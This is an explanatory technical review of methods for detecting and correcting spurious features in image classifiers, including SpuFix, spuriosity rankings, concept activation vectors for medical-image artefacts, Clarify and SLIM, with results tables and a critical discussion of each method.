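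Since $\alpha$ measures the difference from the class average, SpuFix caps the feeder's contribution at its average for hummingbird photographs. This lowers the hummingbird score of every image with an above-average contribution, including photographs of real hummingbirds at feeders, which lose the same points. No other class score changes, so a judgement about flowers in hummingbird pictures does not affect the "daisy" score.

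Other classifiers have different units, so SpuFix needs a matching direction in each of them. It finds one from the training images of the class, by taking the new classifier's own centred contributions $\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k$ and averaging them with the robust network's $\alpha$ values as weights:

$$d_l \;\propto\; \sum_s \alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)\,\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big).$$

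The result is the direction that varies most closely with the original component. The images can therefore be used to apply a judgement about one network to another without new labelling.

| Classifier (2023 or earlier) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
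| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k first | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The AUC gain is large for the robust network, in which people labelled the components, and much smaller after transfer to other classifiers. In the robust network, the AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues don't regard all of this drop as a loss, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often missing from the cropped test photograph and the network had been relying on the object's surroundings. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points in most other classifiers, but by 0.4 points in two ResNet-50 variants.

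These gains have a circularity problem, since the same components selected the test images and defined the correction. As a check, the team collected 30 new pictures of feeders, Venetian buildings and American flags without using any model to choose them. The robust network labelled 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" before SpuFix, and seven afterwards. The sample is small, but it suggests that the correction works beyond its own test set. The correction doesn't supply the right answer, though. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include "flag", and the corrected network labelled several of the flags "parachute".

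### Putting a whole class in order

Wang and colleagues take the neurons that crowd workers had labelled for Salient ImageNet and use them to rank all the images of a class. Each image gets a *spuriosity* score,

$$\frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{j\in N_k}\frac{a_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}},$$

where $N_k$ is the set of neurons judged spurious for class $k$, and $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$ over the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a neuron with large activations from dominating the average. In the class "otter", the highest-ranked photographs show otters in water and the lowest-ranked show them on land.

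The lowest-ranked images are also useful. Salient ImageNet used only the images in which a pattern was strongest, but testing whether a classifier can recognize otters when there is no water in the image requires photographs of otters on land. Wang and colleagues define the *spurious gap* as accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus accuracy on the ten lowest. They measured it in 2022 and 2023 for 89 classifiers, over the 357 classes with a labelled spurious neuron. Every classifier was less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, by between 10 and 30 percentage points on average.

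The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between classifiers, and two classifiers usually had large gaps in the same classes (average correlation 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the training method. This is plausible, and it would justify using one network's neurons to test all the others. But every classifier was tested on the same ten low-ranked images, so the gap could also be shared because those images are difficult for some other reason, such as an odd pose.

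The neurons can also rank images from other datasets. Wang and colleagues kept the robust ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to study gender bias in hair-colour classification, they found neurons that responded to faces. The highest-ranked images for "brown hair" showed people with brown skin and the lowest-ranked showed people with light skin, which suggests that a classifier could fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. On another set of faces, a neuron for suits and ties contributed to the class "male".

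### Retraining on the low-ranked images

To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five classifiers on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. They stopped once the gap fell below 5 points. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

They also tried retraining on images that the classifier had misclassified, a common approach in other research. This reduced the gap only a little and lowered overall accuracy more. They suspect that many of the errors come from wrong labels, which would make these images poor training material. The low-ranked images, by contrast, are unusual in a way that a person has already examined, though only in five examples.

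The gap can shrink because accuracy rises on otters out of water or because it falls on otters in water. The second happened here, at least partly. Classifiers retrained on low-ranked images were far less accurate on high-ranked images than classifiers retrained on random ones. Whether the smaller gap justifies that loss depends on which photographs the classifier will be used on.

### When more of the cue lowers accuracy

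The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes (about 56). One of them was "car wheel", where the spurious cue is the body of a car. Classifiers were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the photographs with the most of this cue.

Wang and colleagues call this *spurious feature collision*. A car body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for several classes of car, so the classifier labels a photograph that shows a whole car "sports car" or something similar. Such collisions could be widespread, since 63.8% of the spurious features in their study were core for some other class.

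In the five classes with the most negative gaps, many of the classifier's apparent errors came from ImageNet allowing only one label per photograph. Wang and colleagues checked these classes against a later set of ImageNet labels that records every object in a picture. Among the top tenth of images by spuriosity, 80% contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. Retraining on low-ranked images is unlikely to help, because the classifier already does better on those. The researchers suggest using the ranking to flag doubtful labels instead, and cropping some of the photographs to the region where the core neurons respond.

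### Checking each image or relying on the order

Two people looked at every image in the Spurious ImageNet test set, so the set is small but its contents are fairly certain. For the spuriosity rankings, people judged each neuron from five images, and the resulting order covers roughly 460,000 training photographs that nobody inspected individually.

The crowd study behind the rankings checked only the top fifth of each class, while the retraining relies on the lowest-ranked images. A low activation might mean that there is no water, or that the water looks different from that in the top images. If some of the 100 "dry" otters are wet, the retraining still teaches the classifier to associate water with otters. A few such errors would probably only weaken the effect. The extra labour is easier to justify for a test set meant to show feeders without hummingbirds, where a single overlooked hummingbird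 would cause a correct answer to be counted as a mistake.

More recent methods replace much of the human checking with object detectors, programs that locate named things in a picture. *SpurLens* criticises the earlier rankings for finding no cue in nearly two thirds of ImageNet classes. In its method, GPT-4 proposes cues and a detector ranks the images by how confidently it finds each one. *SpurLens* then measures the spurious gap of image-and-text models for each cue. Unlike the crowd study, its human check included the lowest-ranked images. In 90% of the ImageNet cases they examined, people agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present.

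It also measures both kinds of error. Across 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, recognised the object in 97.0% of images with the most influential cue and 83.3% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model reported it in 18.8% of images with the cue and 1.9% of those without.

*DASH* (2025) automatically searches billions of web images for those in which the model under test reports an object but a detector doesn't. It then retrieves each image's nearest neighbours to test whether the model makes the same mistake on them, and groups the ones where it does. The detector checks that the object is absent, as two people did for Spurious ImageNet. If it misses an object that is present, DASH can record the model's correct answer as an error.

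Spurious ImageNet has also been used to test whether instructions can correct these errors. *SpurLens* reports that three models from 2024 wrongly reported the object in 9.5% to 12.5% of the dataset's images with strong cues. Telling the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds made all three worse, and LLaVA 1.6's error rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Giving the models a list of likely cues reduced the false reports, but Llama 3.2 then missed many objects that were there. Its accuracy on a separate set of photographs with both object and cue fell from 95.1% to 73.3%.

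## Finding more images with the same artefact in medical datasets

In the ImageNet studies, people judged a feature from a handful of photographs, and the ranking stayed the same even if someone later found mistakes in it. Pahde and colleagues' method for medical images uses such mistakes to improve the feature.

Artefacts in medical datasets can be common enough to mislead a classifier but too rare to find by browsing. In skin images, colourful plasters mostly appear next to harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the mole is harmless. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) count 184 images with plasters and 260 with rulers in ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. Someone browsing it at random would see a plaster about once every 140 images.

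### Finding the first examples

Pahde and colleagues find their first few examples by looking for unusual explanations. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share, called its *relevance*, among the units that feed into it, and so on back to the pixels. The pixels' relevances form a heatmap.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, computes heatmaps for many images and clusters the similar ones. If a classifier recognises most melanomas by the lesion but a few by a ruler, the ruler images may form their own cluster. Pahde and colleagues mention that SpRAy helped to expose a classifier that recognised horses by photographers' watermarks. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best when the artefact, like these watermarks, is always in roughly the same place.

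When Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to a ResNet50's heatmaps for melanoma, the images with a black circle from the microscope formed a clear cluster, but the images with a ruler were scattered among the rest, since rulers can appear anywhere in an image. The researchers then clustered the relevances of units in a later layer, keeping only each unit's highest value and ignoring its position, which brought the ruler images together.

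One can also cluster the units instead of the images. Two units are similar if they tend to be relevant for the same images. A person then looks at example images for any group that stands apart. In the same network, this revealed units for rulers and for a bluish tint.

In *Reveal to Revise*, the framework that the 2025 method extends, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. The networks used the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place next to the hand to show which side it is. The letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size. SpRAy produced no cluster for this artefact, and the researchers found it only by inspecting units.

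An unusual explanation may reflect a rare but valid medical sign, so someone with medical training has to decide whether it points to an artefact. Conversely, a very common artefact won't look unusual. In a test on heart recordings, Pahde and colleagues inserted noise into half of those with one condition. The noisy recordings formed a cluster, but it didn't stand apart from the others. A method that looks for typical explanations instead of outliers found them, in a group that covered 50% of the test recordings for that condition.

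### Fitting a direction to an artefact

The program now has a small set of images with an artefact, such as a ruler, and many others that it provisionally treats as clean. It computes a concept activation vector (CAV) from both sets. Researchers introduced CAVs in 2018 to test how sensitive a network is to a concept chosen by a person.

For each image, the program records the activations of one layer, again keeping only each unit's highest value across the picture. Call this list $a_i$, and let $t_i$ be $+1$ if image $i$ has a ruler and $-1$ if it doesn't. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two groups, then looks for a list of weights $h$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

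$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-t_i\,(h\cdot a_i+b)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert h\rVert .$$

The penalty for an image is zero if $h\cdot a_i+b$ is at least 1 for a ruler image or at most $-1$ for a clean one. Otherwise, it grows with the distance from that threshold. The last term keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it does so. The resulting $h$ is the CAV.

A direction that detects rulers well may not be the right one to subtract when removing them. Suppose unit 1 responds equally to rulers and hair, and unit 2 responds only to hair. The weights $(1,-1)$ cancel out the hair and leave a clean ruler score. But a ruler changes only unit 1, so it shifts the activations along $(1,0)$. Subtracting $(1,-1)$ to remove the ruler would also raise the activation of the hair unit.

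Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer a *pattern-CAV* for changing a model, though they use the SVM for search. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern-CAV is the mean activations of images with the artefact minus the mean activations of those without it. In the example, this gives $(1,0)$, as long as hair is equally common in both groups.

### One round of annotation

In the 2023 framework, the labels came directly from a SpRAy cluster or from the images most relevant to a suspicious unit. The 2025 version adds a loop. The program computes

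$$s(x)=h\cdot a(x)$$

for every image still labelled clean and puts the highest scorers in front of a person, who marks the ones that do contain a ruler. The program fits a new CAV to the corrected labels and ranks the remaining images again. The loop ends when the labels stop changing.

The published procedure sends an image for inspection only if it is labelled clean. If the starting cluster includes an image without a ruler, that image is never rechecked and continues to influence every new CAV, so it makes sense to check the starting images with particular care.

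The score can also use relevances instead of activations. An activation depends only on the image, whereas relevance also depends on the class whose score LRP divides up. The ResNet50 used the same ruler units for "melanoma" and for "benign keratosis", a harmless growth, but a ruler image can have a high relevance for one class and a low relevance for the other. For a feature like the flower neuron, which is spurious for a butterfly and core for a daisy, relevance would allow a separate ranking for each class. Pahde and colleagues describe this option, but their retrieval test uses activations.

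### How well the rankings worked

The tests used three image collections, each containing real artefacts. The researchers also made altered versions in which they inserted another artefact into images of one class.

| Collection | Images | Real artefacts | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | Plaster, ruler, skin marker, reflection | Black microscope circle in 20% of melanoma images |
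| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 | Insertion tube, mostly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | Pacemaker, mostly with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged-heart images |

When researchers insert an artefact themselves, they know exactly which images contain it. They can also add it to every test image to see whether the classifier depends on it. ResNet50 classified 87% of ordinary skin images correctly, but only 28% when all of them had a black circle. The share of non-melanoma images it labelled "melanoma" rose from 2% to 85%.

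Pahde and colleagues fitted CAVs to several layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 and to the last layer of a vision transformer, then used them to rank test images not used in the fitting. They evaluated the rankings with AUROC and average precision (AP). AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the Spurious ImageNet test, and here it compares images with and without the artefact. AP is the average of the precision values at the ranks of the images with the artefact. If three such images are at ranks 1, 2 and 6, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the AP is 0.83.

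Average precision (AP) is more useful than AUROC for rare artefacts. In VGG16's thirteenth convolutional layer, the timestamp CAV had an AUROC of 0.98 but an AP of only 0.43. Precision is lower because timestamps are rare, as it was when water became rare in the earlier example.

| AP, higher is better | VGG16 CAV, layer 4 | VGG16 CAV, layer 13 | ResNet50 CAV, block 3 | ResNet50 best neuron, block 3 |
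|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Pacemaker | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Microscope circle | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Brightness | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

CAVs had the higher AP in 50 of the 54 combinations of artefact and layer, and tied with the best neuron in one more. The comparison was fair, since Pahde and colleagues used labelled validation images to pick the best neuron in each layer. But the highest AP for pacemakers, 0.95, came from a single neuron in ResNet50's last block. The CAV in that block reached 0.77, and the best pacemaker CAV in any network reached 0.87. An SVM could in principle have put all its weight on that neuron, but it probably didn't because it minimises a penalty on the training images rather than maximising AP on new ones. It would be sensible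 to try the best single neuron as well as the CAV, since both need the same labels.

A layer that works for one artefact or network may fail for another, so labelled images are needed to choose one. The pacemaker ranking was almost useless in VGG16's fourth convolutional layer but good in the tenth (AP 0.87). For timestamps, VGG16's fourth layer was the best and its thirteenth the worst, whereas in ResNet50 the later blocks did better than the earlier ones.

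Some of the images counted as errors did contain artefacts. Pahde and colleagues looked at images scoring around the 99th percentile of those labelled clean and found rulers, pacemakers and faint traces of ink that earlier annotators had missed. In the tests with inserted artefacts, high-scoring "clean" images contained natural artefacts that resembled the inserted ones. AP treats these images as mistakes, so it understates how well the rankings work. The researchers show examples but don't give a count, so the size of the effect is unknown.

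A more important gap is that the test doesn't follow the loop itself. It measures how well a CAV ranks images when fitted to existing labels, but not how good the ranking is after the first handful of images or how many rounds it then takes to reach an AP of 0.9.

### Marking where the artefact is

Some corrections require specifying which pixels to ignore, and a CAV can also help find them. The score $s(x)$ is a sum of terms $h_j a_j(x)$, one for each unit. Pahde and colleagues start LRP from these terms instead of a class score, so the heatmap shows which pixels produced the *ruler* score. Otsu's method then thresholds the heatmap to give a mask that marks each pixel as artefact or not.

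Because the researchers had inserted the timestamps and circles themselves, they could compare the masks with the true regions. They used intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the true region divided by the total area they cover. For timestamps, the best IoU was 0.68 in ResNet50 and 0.60 in VGG16. For the microscope circle, IoU ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 across all the layers tested.

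This is because both networks responded to the border of the circle and not to the whole black area. If the black area covers 40% of a picture and the mask marks a thin strip of it covering 5% of the picture, the IoU is only 0.125, even though every marked pixel is correct. The masks may accurately show what the networks use, since a uniform black area has no pattern apart from its edge, but they fail to cover the whole area a person would call the artefact. Pahde and colleagues also used the masks to train the networks to ignore the circle. The masks worked about as well as exact ones in VGG16, but less well in ResNet50.

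The best layer for finding images with an artefact may not be the best for locating the artefact within them. VGG16's fourth layer gave the best timestamp ranking but the worst timestamp masks, with an IoU of 0.26. No layer can locate extra brightness, because it affects the whole picture.

### What human checking catches and what it costs

If a program labelled the highest-scoring images "ruler" without a person checking them, its mistakes could reinforce each other. Hairs and ruler markings are both thin lines, so a CAV fitted to a few rulers might also give hairy skin a high score. If the program then labelled those images "ruler" and refitted the CAV, the new one would respond to hair even more strongly. A person can prevent this by rejecting the images of hairy skin in the first round, so that the final CAV still responds to rulers.

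Pahde and colleagues don't report how long the checking takes, but five rounds of 100 images, for example, would cover 500 images, or about 2% of ISIC2019. A random 500 would include about five of the 260 rulers. With a good ranking, checking the same number of images could find most of them. Each image may cost more to check than in the ImageNet studies, because telling an artefact from a medical sign can require an expert, whose time is far more expensive than a crowd worker's.

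Checking the top of the list doesn't reveal images with the artefact that are missing from it. If the loop stops with 60 images with rulers still among the 25,000 labelled clean, a random sample of 100 from that group would probably contain none. Sampling below the cut-off, as advised earlier, works for water that appears in a tenth of the photographs, but an artefact this rare requires a sample of thousands.

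### When the direction isn't only the artefact

Pahde and colleagues name several weaknesses of CAVs, including that a direction may mix the artefact with something medically useful. In their example, a network may use overlapping directions for the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion and for natural differences in skin tone. In the 2023 experiments, after they trained a VGG-16 to ignore skin markers, the share of relevance on plasters also fell, from 45.5% to 35.0%, which hints at such mixing.

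A CAV also assumes that one flat boundary can separate images with the artefact from images without it, which may not be true in any layer. More rounds of checking would improve the labels but wouldn't separate the two groups in a layer where they overlap.

Poorly chosen starting images are another problem. In ISIC2019, the labelled plasters appear only next to one kind of harmless mole. A CAV fitted to these images could respond partly to the mole, so it might miss a plaster next to a melanoma, where a classifier's reliance on plasters does the most harm. The near-perfect AP for plasters doesn't rule this out, because the test images follow the same pattern.

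Rane, Pahde and colleagues show how much correlations like this can mislead. They trained a VGG-16 on skin images after removing all 795 with a natural microscope circle, so the network could not learn to associate circles with melanoma. They then analysed it using images where they had added circles to some of the melanomas. Two standard CAV-based measures of how much a classifier relies on a concept stayed high for the circle. The score from a linear probe, which measures how well the activations predict the artefact, rose as the circle's correlation with melanoma increased.

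Their alternative, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled artefacts and diagnoses at once. It assigns any variation that two of them share to the stronger one, and reports what none of them explains as a remainder. In the last two layers, ICON gave the circle less than 1% of the importance. In networks trained with circles in up to 90% of the melanomas, the circle's share in the output rose to 43%.

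ICON also found that both the clean network and one trained on circles represented the circle in their early layers, but only the second still represented it strongly near the output. An early layer can therefore be useful for finding images with an artefact, even though it doesn't reliably show whether the classifier uses that artefact. ICON can't discover artefacts that nobody has labelled, because it needs a few hundred labelled images, which an annotation loop could provide.

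### Other ways to find artefacts in medical images

Since then, researchers have used other parts of a network to search for medical artefacts. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an attention head, a component that sets how much weight each patch of an image receives. On one chest X-ray, the head gave 35% of its weight to a corner patch containing printed text, about 68 times what the patch would get if the weight were spread evenly. The head favoured that corner in 123 of 200 X-rays, and the corner had more contrast in those images, which is consistent with printed text. High attention could help find X-rays with text on them, but it doesn't by itself show that the text changes the diagnosis.

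*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) reduces the checking to one judgement per feature. The researchers looked at all 74 features produced by a sparse autoencoder trained on microscope slides of tissue. They judged five to be artefacts or irrelevant to diagnosis, such as blurred areas and the edges of the tissue, and set those to zero while training the classifier. This is much less work than inspecting images over repeated rounds, but zeroing a feature that responds to both blur and disease would also remove information about the disease.

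*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) searches with words instead of a CAV. A vision-language model writes descriptions of images, and a second model scores how well each description picks out its own image from a batch of others. Training on these scores teaches the first model to write more distinctive descriptions. In ISIC images, the descriptions revealed coloured calibration patches, which appear with harmless lesions. The descriptions identified images with patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. After the flagged images were removed and a simple classifier was retrained, the error rate that patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. The search missed about one in six of the patch images, which stayed in the training data and may partly explain why the error rate remained so high.

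## Spreading a written description or a judgement of attention: Clarify and SLIM

In S²COPE, models both wrote the descriptions and matched them to images. In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a person writes the description instead, after looking at a classifier's mistakes. It can be as short as "water background". In *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024), people only answer yes or no to whether the classifier's attention is on the right part of a picture.

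Both methods use these answers to sort uninspected images into groups. A *group label*, such as "waterbird, on land", combines an image's class with a mark for whether a cue is present. With group labels, a program can retrain a classifier to do well on every group, but people normally have to mark every image first. All but one of the correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels.

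Both teams test their methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. The Waterbirds images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Xuan and colleagues count 1,057 waterbirds on water in its training set and 56 on land. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. The rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

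### From a phrase to two groups

Clarify matches phrases to images with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers $e_I$ and a text into a list $e_T$ of the same length, and its training brings the lists of matching pairs closer together. The similarity is

$$\text{sim}(I,T)=\frac{e_I\cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert},$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This is the familiar $s(x)=w\cdot a(x)$ with lengths scaled to 1, except that $w$ comes from a phrase instead of labelled images. Anyone who can name a cue can therefore search for it without collecting examples.

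The interface shows validation images (images kept out of training) from one class at a time, with those the classifier got right on the left and its errors on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". In Lee and colleagues' example, a classifier recognises blue squares but mistakes red ones for ovals, so the user types "red". The program then splits the images into two groups by whether their similarity to "red" exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and displays both. If red squares end up in the wrong group, the user can try "crimson" or "red square".

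The user also sees an Error Score between 0 and 1, which measures how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers:

$$\text{Error Score}=2\,(\text{Acc}_\tau-0.5).$$

$\text{Acc}_\tau$ is the average of the percentage of errors above the threshold and the percentage of correct answers below it, at the threshold that makes this average highest. The user can keep that threshold or choose another after looking at some images.

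A phrase can over-generalise a lot and still get a respectable Error Score. Suppose a class has 40 errors and 160 correct answers, and a phrase matches 30 of the errors and 40 of the correct answers. It matches 75% of the errors and excludes 75% of the correct answers, so its Error Score is 0.5. Yet the classifier got 40 of the 70 matching images, or 57%, right.

To correct the classifier, the program applies the phrase and threshold to the *training* images of the same class. This gives a set $D_>$ that matches the phrase and a set $D_\le$ that doesn't. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

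$$\max\big(\mathcal L(D_>),\;\mathcal L(D_\le)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the average penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 1.2 on waterbirds in forests and 0.1 on the rest, training works on the forest images until the two are about equal. Matching images that the classifier already handles well pull down the average for $D_>$, so they dilute the correction without reversing it.

### What 26 people wrote

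Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. All were native English speakers with some programming experience, but they didn't need to know anything about machine learning. After a short tutorial, they described errors in the class with the highest error rate in each dataset, which took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. Many wrote "forest" or "trees" for Waterbirds and "men" for CelebA. Some also noticed that the classifier often failed on dirty blond and bleached hair, a problem Lee and colleagues hadn't known about.

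The table compares the results with ordinary training and with two methods that use group labels. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever labelled group has the highest loss, and DFR retrains the last layer on data balanced across groups. All of them keep a CLIP ResNet-50 fixed and train only the last layer.

| Results from 2024 | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
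|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| DFR, group labels | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO, group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The CelebA result is impressive for under three minutes' work, although balancing the classes, which requires no phrase, gives about two thirds of the same gain over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the average participant raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by almost 12. In a larger CLIP network, ordinary training reached 79.5% on the worst group, and a phrase written by one of the researchers raised this to only 81.8%.

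These averages probably overstate the method's benefit, because they use each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked by worst-group accuracy after retraining. Someone without group labels would have to choose a phrase by its Error Score. For some CelebA participants the best phrase was "glasses", "pink" or "smiles", none of which describes the known problem with blond men. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving extra weight to whichever half of the blond images the classifier classifies less accurately, almost regardless of how the phrase divides them.

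The group-label results also vary between measurements. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports 75.1% for Group DRO on Waterbirds with a CLIP ResNet-50, six points below the figure in the table. The average participant is behind group labels on both measurements, but by six points less on this one.

### Thirty-one phrases for ImageNet

ImageNet has too many classes for anyone to browse, so Lee and colleagues first dropped those with accuracy below 20% or above 80%, which have too few correct answers or too few errors to compare. For the rest, one program captioned the images and another extracted up to 50 keywords per class. The researchers then went through the 100 classes whose keywords had the highest Error Scores and wrote the phrases themselves, using the top ten keywords as suggestions.

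The researchers ended up with 31 phrases for 31 classes. In "sliding door", for example, the classifier recognised doors inside buildings but failed on car doors. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder half of each class from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The researchers chose the phrases and measured the gain on the same validation images, which may exaggerate it. The weaknesses seem real, since the original classifier also did worse on the harder half in 25 of the 31 classes in ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set.

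Lee and colleagues call all 31 cues spurious, but "black minivan" and "pink velvet" describe the object itself. Singla and Feizi's workers would presumably have called those features core. A Clarify user judges that the classifier often fails on such images. That judgement is useful for reweighting but would be a poor reason to remove the feature.

### Judging where a network looks

Answering SLIM's question is easier than writing a phrase, which requires the user to work out what the errors share. People see a photograph next to a copy with a Grad-CAM heatmap, which highlights the regions behind a prediction, and say whether the highlighted region is part of the object. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) also replaces hand-drawn maps with yes-or-no answers, but in the SLIM paper, Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind needed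 an answer for every training image.

To reduce the number of answers it needs, SLIM looks for images on which the network behaves similarly. It takes the features $F$ from a late layer and weights them by the heatmap $A$. The result, $F_A$, mostly describes the parts of the image the network attended to. A program called UMAP then places all the images on a two-dimensional map, where images with similar $F_A$ are close together. Xuan and colleagues call this map the attention space.

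A clustering algorithm divides the map into one cluster for each judgement people will make. People judge the image nearest the centre of each cluster, and the program extends each judgement to neighbouring images. On Waterbirds, 120 judgements cover 4,795 training images, or about 40 images each. On CelebA, 200 judgements cover 162,770 images, or about 800 each, about 20 times as many as on Waterbirds.

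At the 4.5 seconds per answer that Xuan and colleagues measured, 120 judgements of attention take about nine minutes. Labelling the background of every Waterbirds training image, at 4.9 seconds each, would take six and a half hours. People also agreed more about attention than about backgrounds. With a separate group of 60 workers for each task, an average of 94.6% gave the most common answer about attention in Waterbirds, compared with 81.9% for backgrounds. The gap was wider on NICO, a set of images of animals in varied settings (95.1% against 70.1%), but its background question had more possible answers, which makes agreement less likely.

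### Building a balanced set

SLIM discards the images whose heatmaps it estimates to be in the wrong place. For the rest, it treats $F_A$ as a description of the object and applies the inverse of the heatmap to get a description of the surroundings. Clustering each of these gives groups such as "this kind of bird, in this kind of place", without anyone naming the place. From object cluster $c$ and surroundings cluster $e$, the program draws

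$$n_{c,e}=N\cdot\frac{1/\rho_c}{\sum_{c'}1/\rho_{c'}}\cdot\frac{1/\rho_{c,e}}{\sum_{e'}1/\rho_{c,e'}}$$

images, where $N$ is the size of the new training set and $\rho$ measures how tightly packed a group is (one divided by the average distance within it). Groups of more varied images therefore contribute more. If one kind of bird appears in two kinds of place, with average distances of 1 and 2, two thirds of its images come from the more varied group.

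The classifier then trains on this smaller set in the ordinary way. In a second version, SLIM builds the set from validation images and retrains only the last layer, as DFR does.

| Worst-group accuracy, ResNet-50 (2024) | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 56.7% |
| SLIM, training images | 89.1% | 89.4% | 79.1% |
| SLIM, validation images | 91.0% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
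| DFR, group labels for validation images | 89.6% | 87.3% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO, group labels for training images | 89.9% | 88.9% | 66.8% |
| *Share of training images judged for SLIM* | 2.5% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| *Share of validation images judged for SLIM* | 3% | 0.35% | 2% |

SLIM roughly matches the methods that use group labels on the first two datasets and does clearly better on skin images, where domain experts judged the heatmaps. On NICO, 40 judgements raised worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 78.0%. Average accuracy fell by about five points on Waterbirds and CelebA but rose on ISIC and NICO. These figures can't be compared directly with Clarify's because the networks had different initial training.

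On Waterbirds, increasing the number of judgements from 60 to 120 raised worst-group accuracy from 78.2% to 89.1%, but 180 judgements gave only 89.3%. Accuracy was more sensitive to the size of the new training set, falling from 89.1% with 10% of the training images to 82.3% with 12%. One possible reason is that there are only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a larger set soon runs out of them and fills up with more common combinations. Finding the right size also requires measuring worst-group accuracy, so in practice a user may still need a few group labels.

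### When a match is the wrong match

The phrase "forest" can match a waterbird that the classifier recognises correctly despite the trees. It can also match a picture without a forest, if CLIP misjudges the image. The Error Score reflects both problems but doesn't separate them. Waterbirds has a background label for every image, so Lee and colleagues could have counted how many of the images above the threshold showed land. They report the accuracy of the retrained classifier instead. They acknowledge that CLIP has limited coverage of specialised fields such as medical imaging, where many matches could be wrong, and that some participants wrote phrases too vague to use, such as "the model is wrong".

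SLIM doesn't have to match words to pictures, but neighbouring images on its map can be alike for the wrong reason. For example, one image's heatmap might cover a heron and some of the reeds around it, while a neighbour's heatmap covers only the reeds around another heron. If a person approves the first heatmap, the approval spreads to the second, and SLIM then treats reeds as part of the bird.

Xuan and colleagues found that images in the same cluster had more similar heatmaps in the attention space than in a map of the ordinary features. This result supports the method but doesn't show what share of the spread judgements a person would reject. They could have measured that share by showing people a random sample of the neighbours. SLIM can't correct cues such as colour or lighting, because a heatmap may cover the bird while the network responds to the bird's colour.

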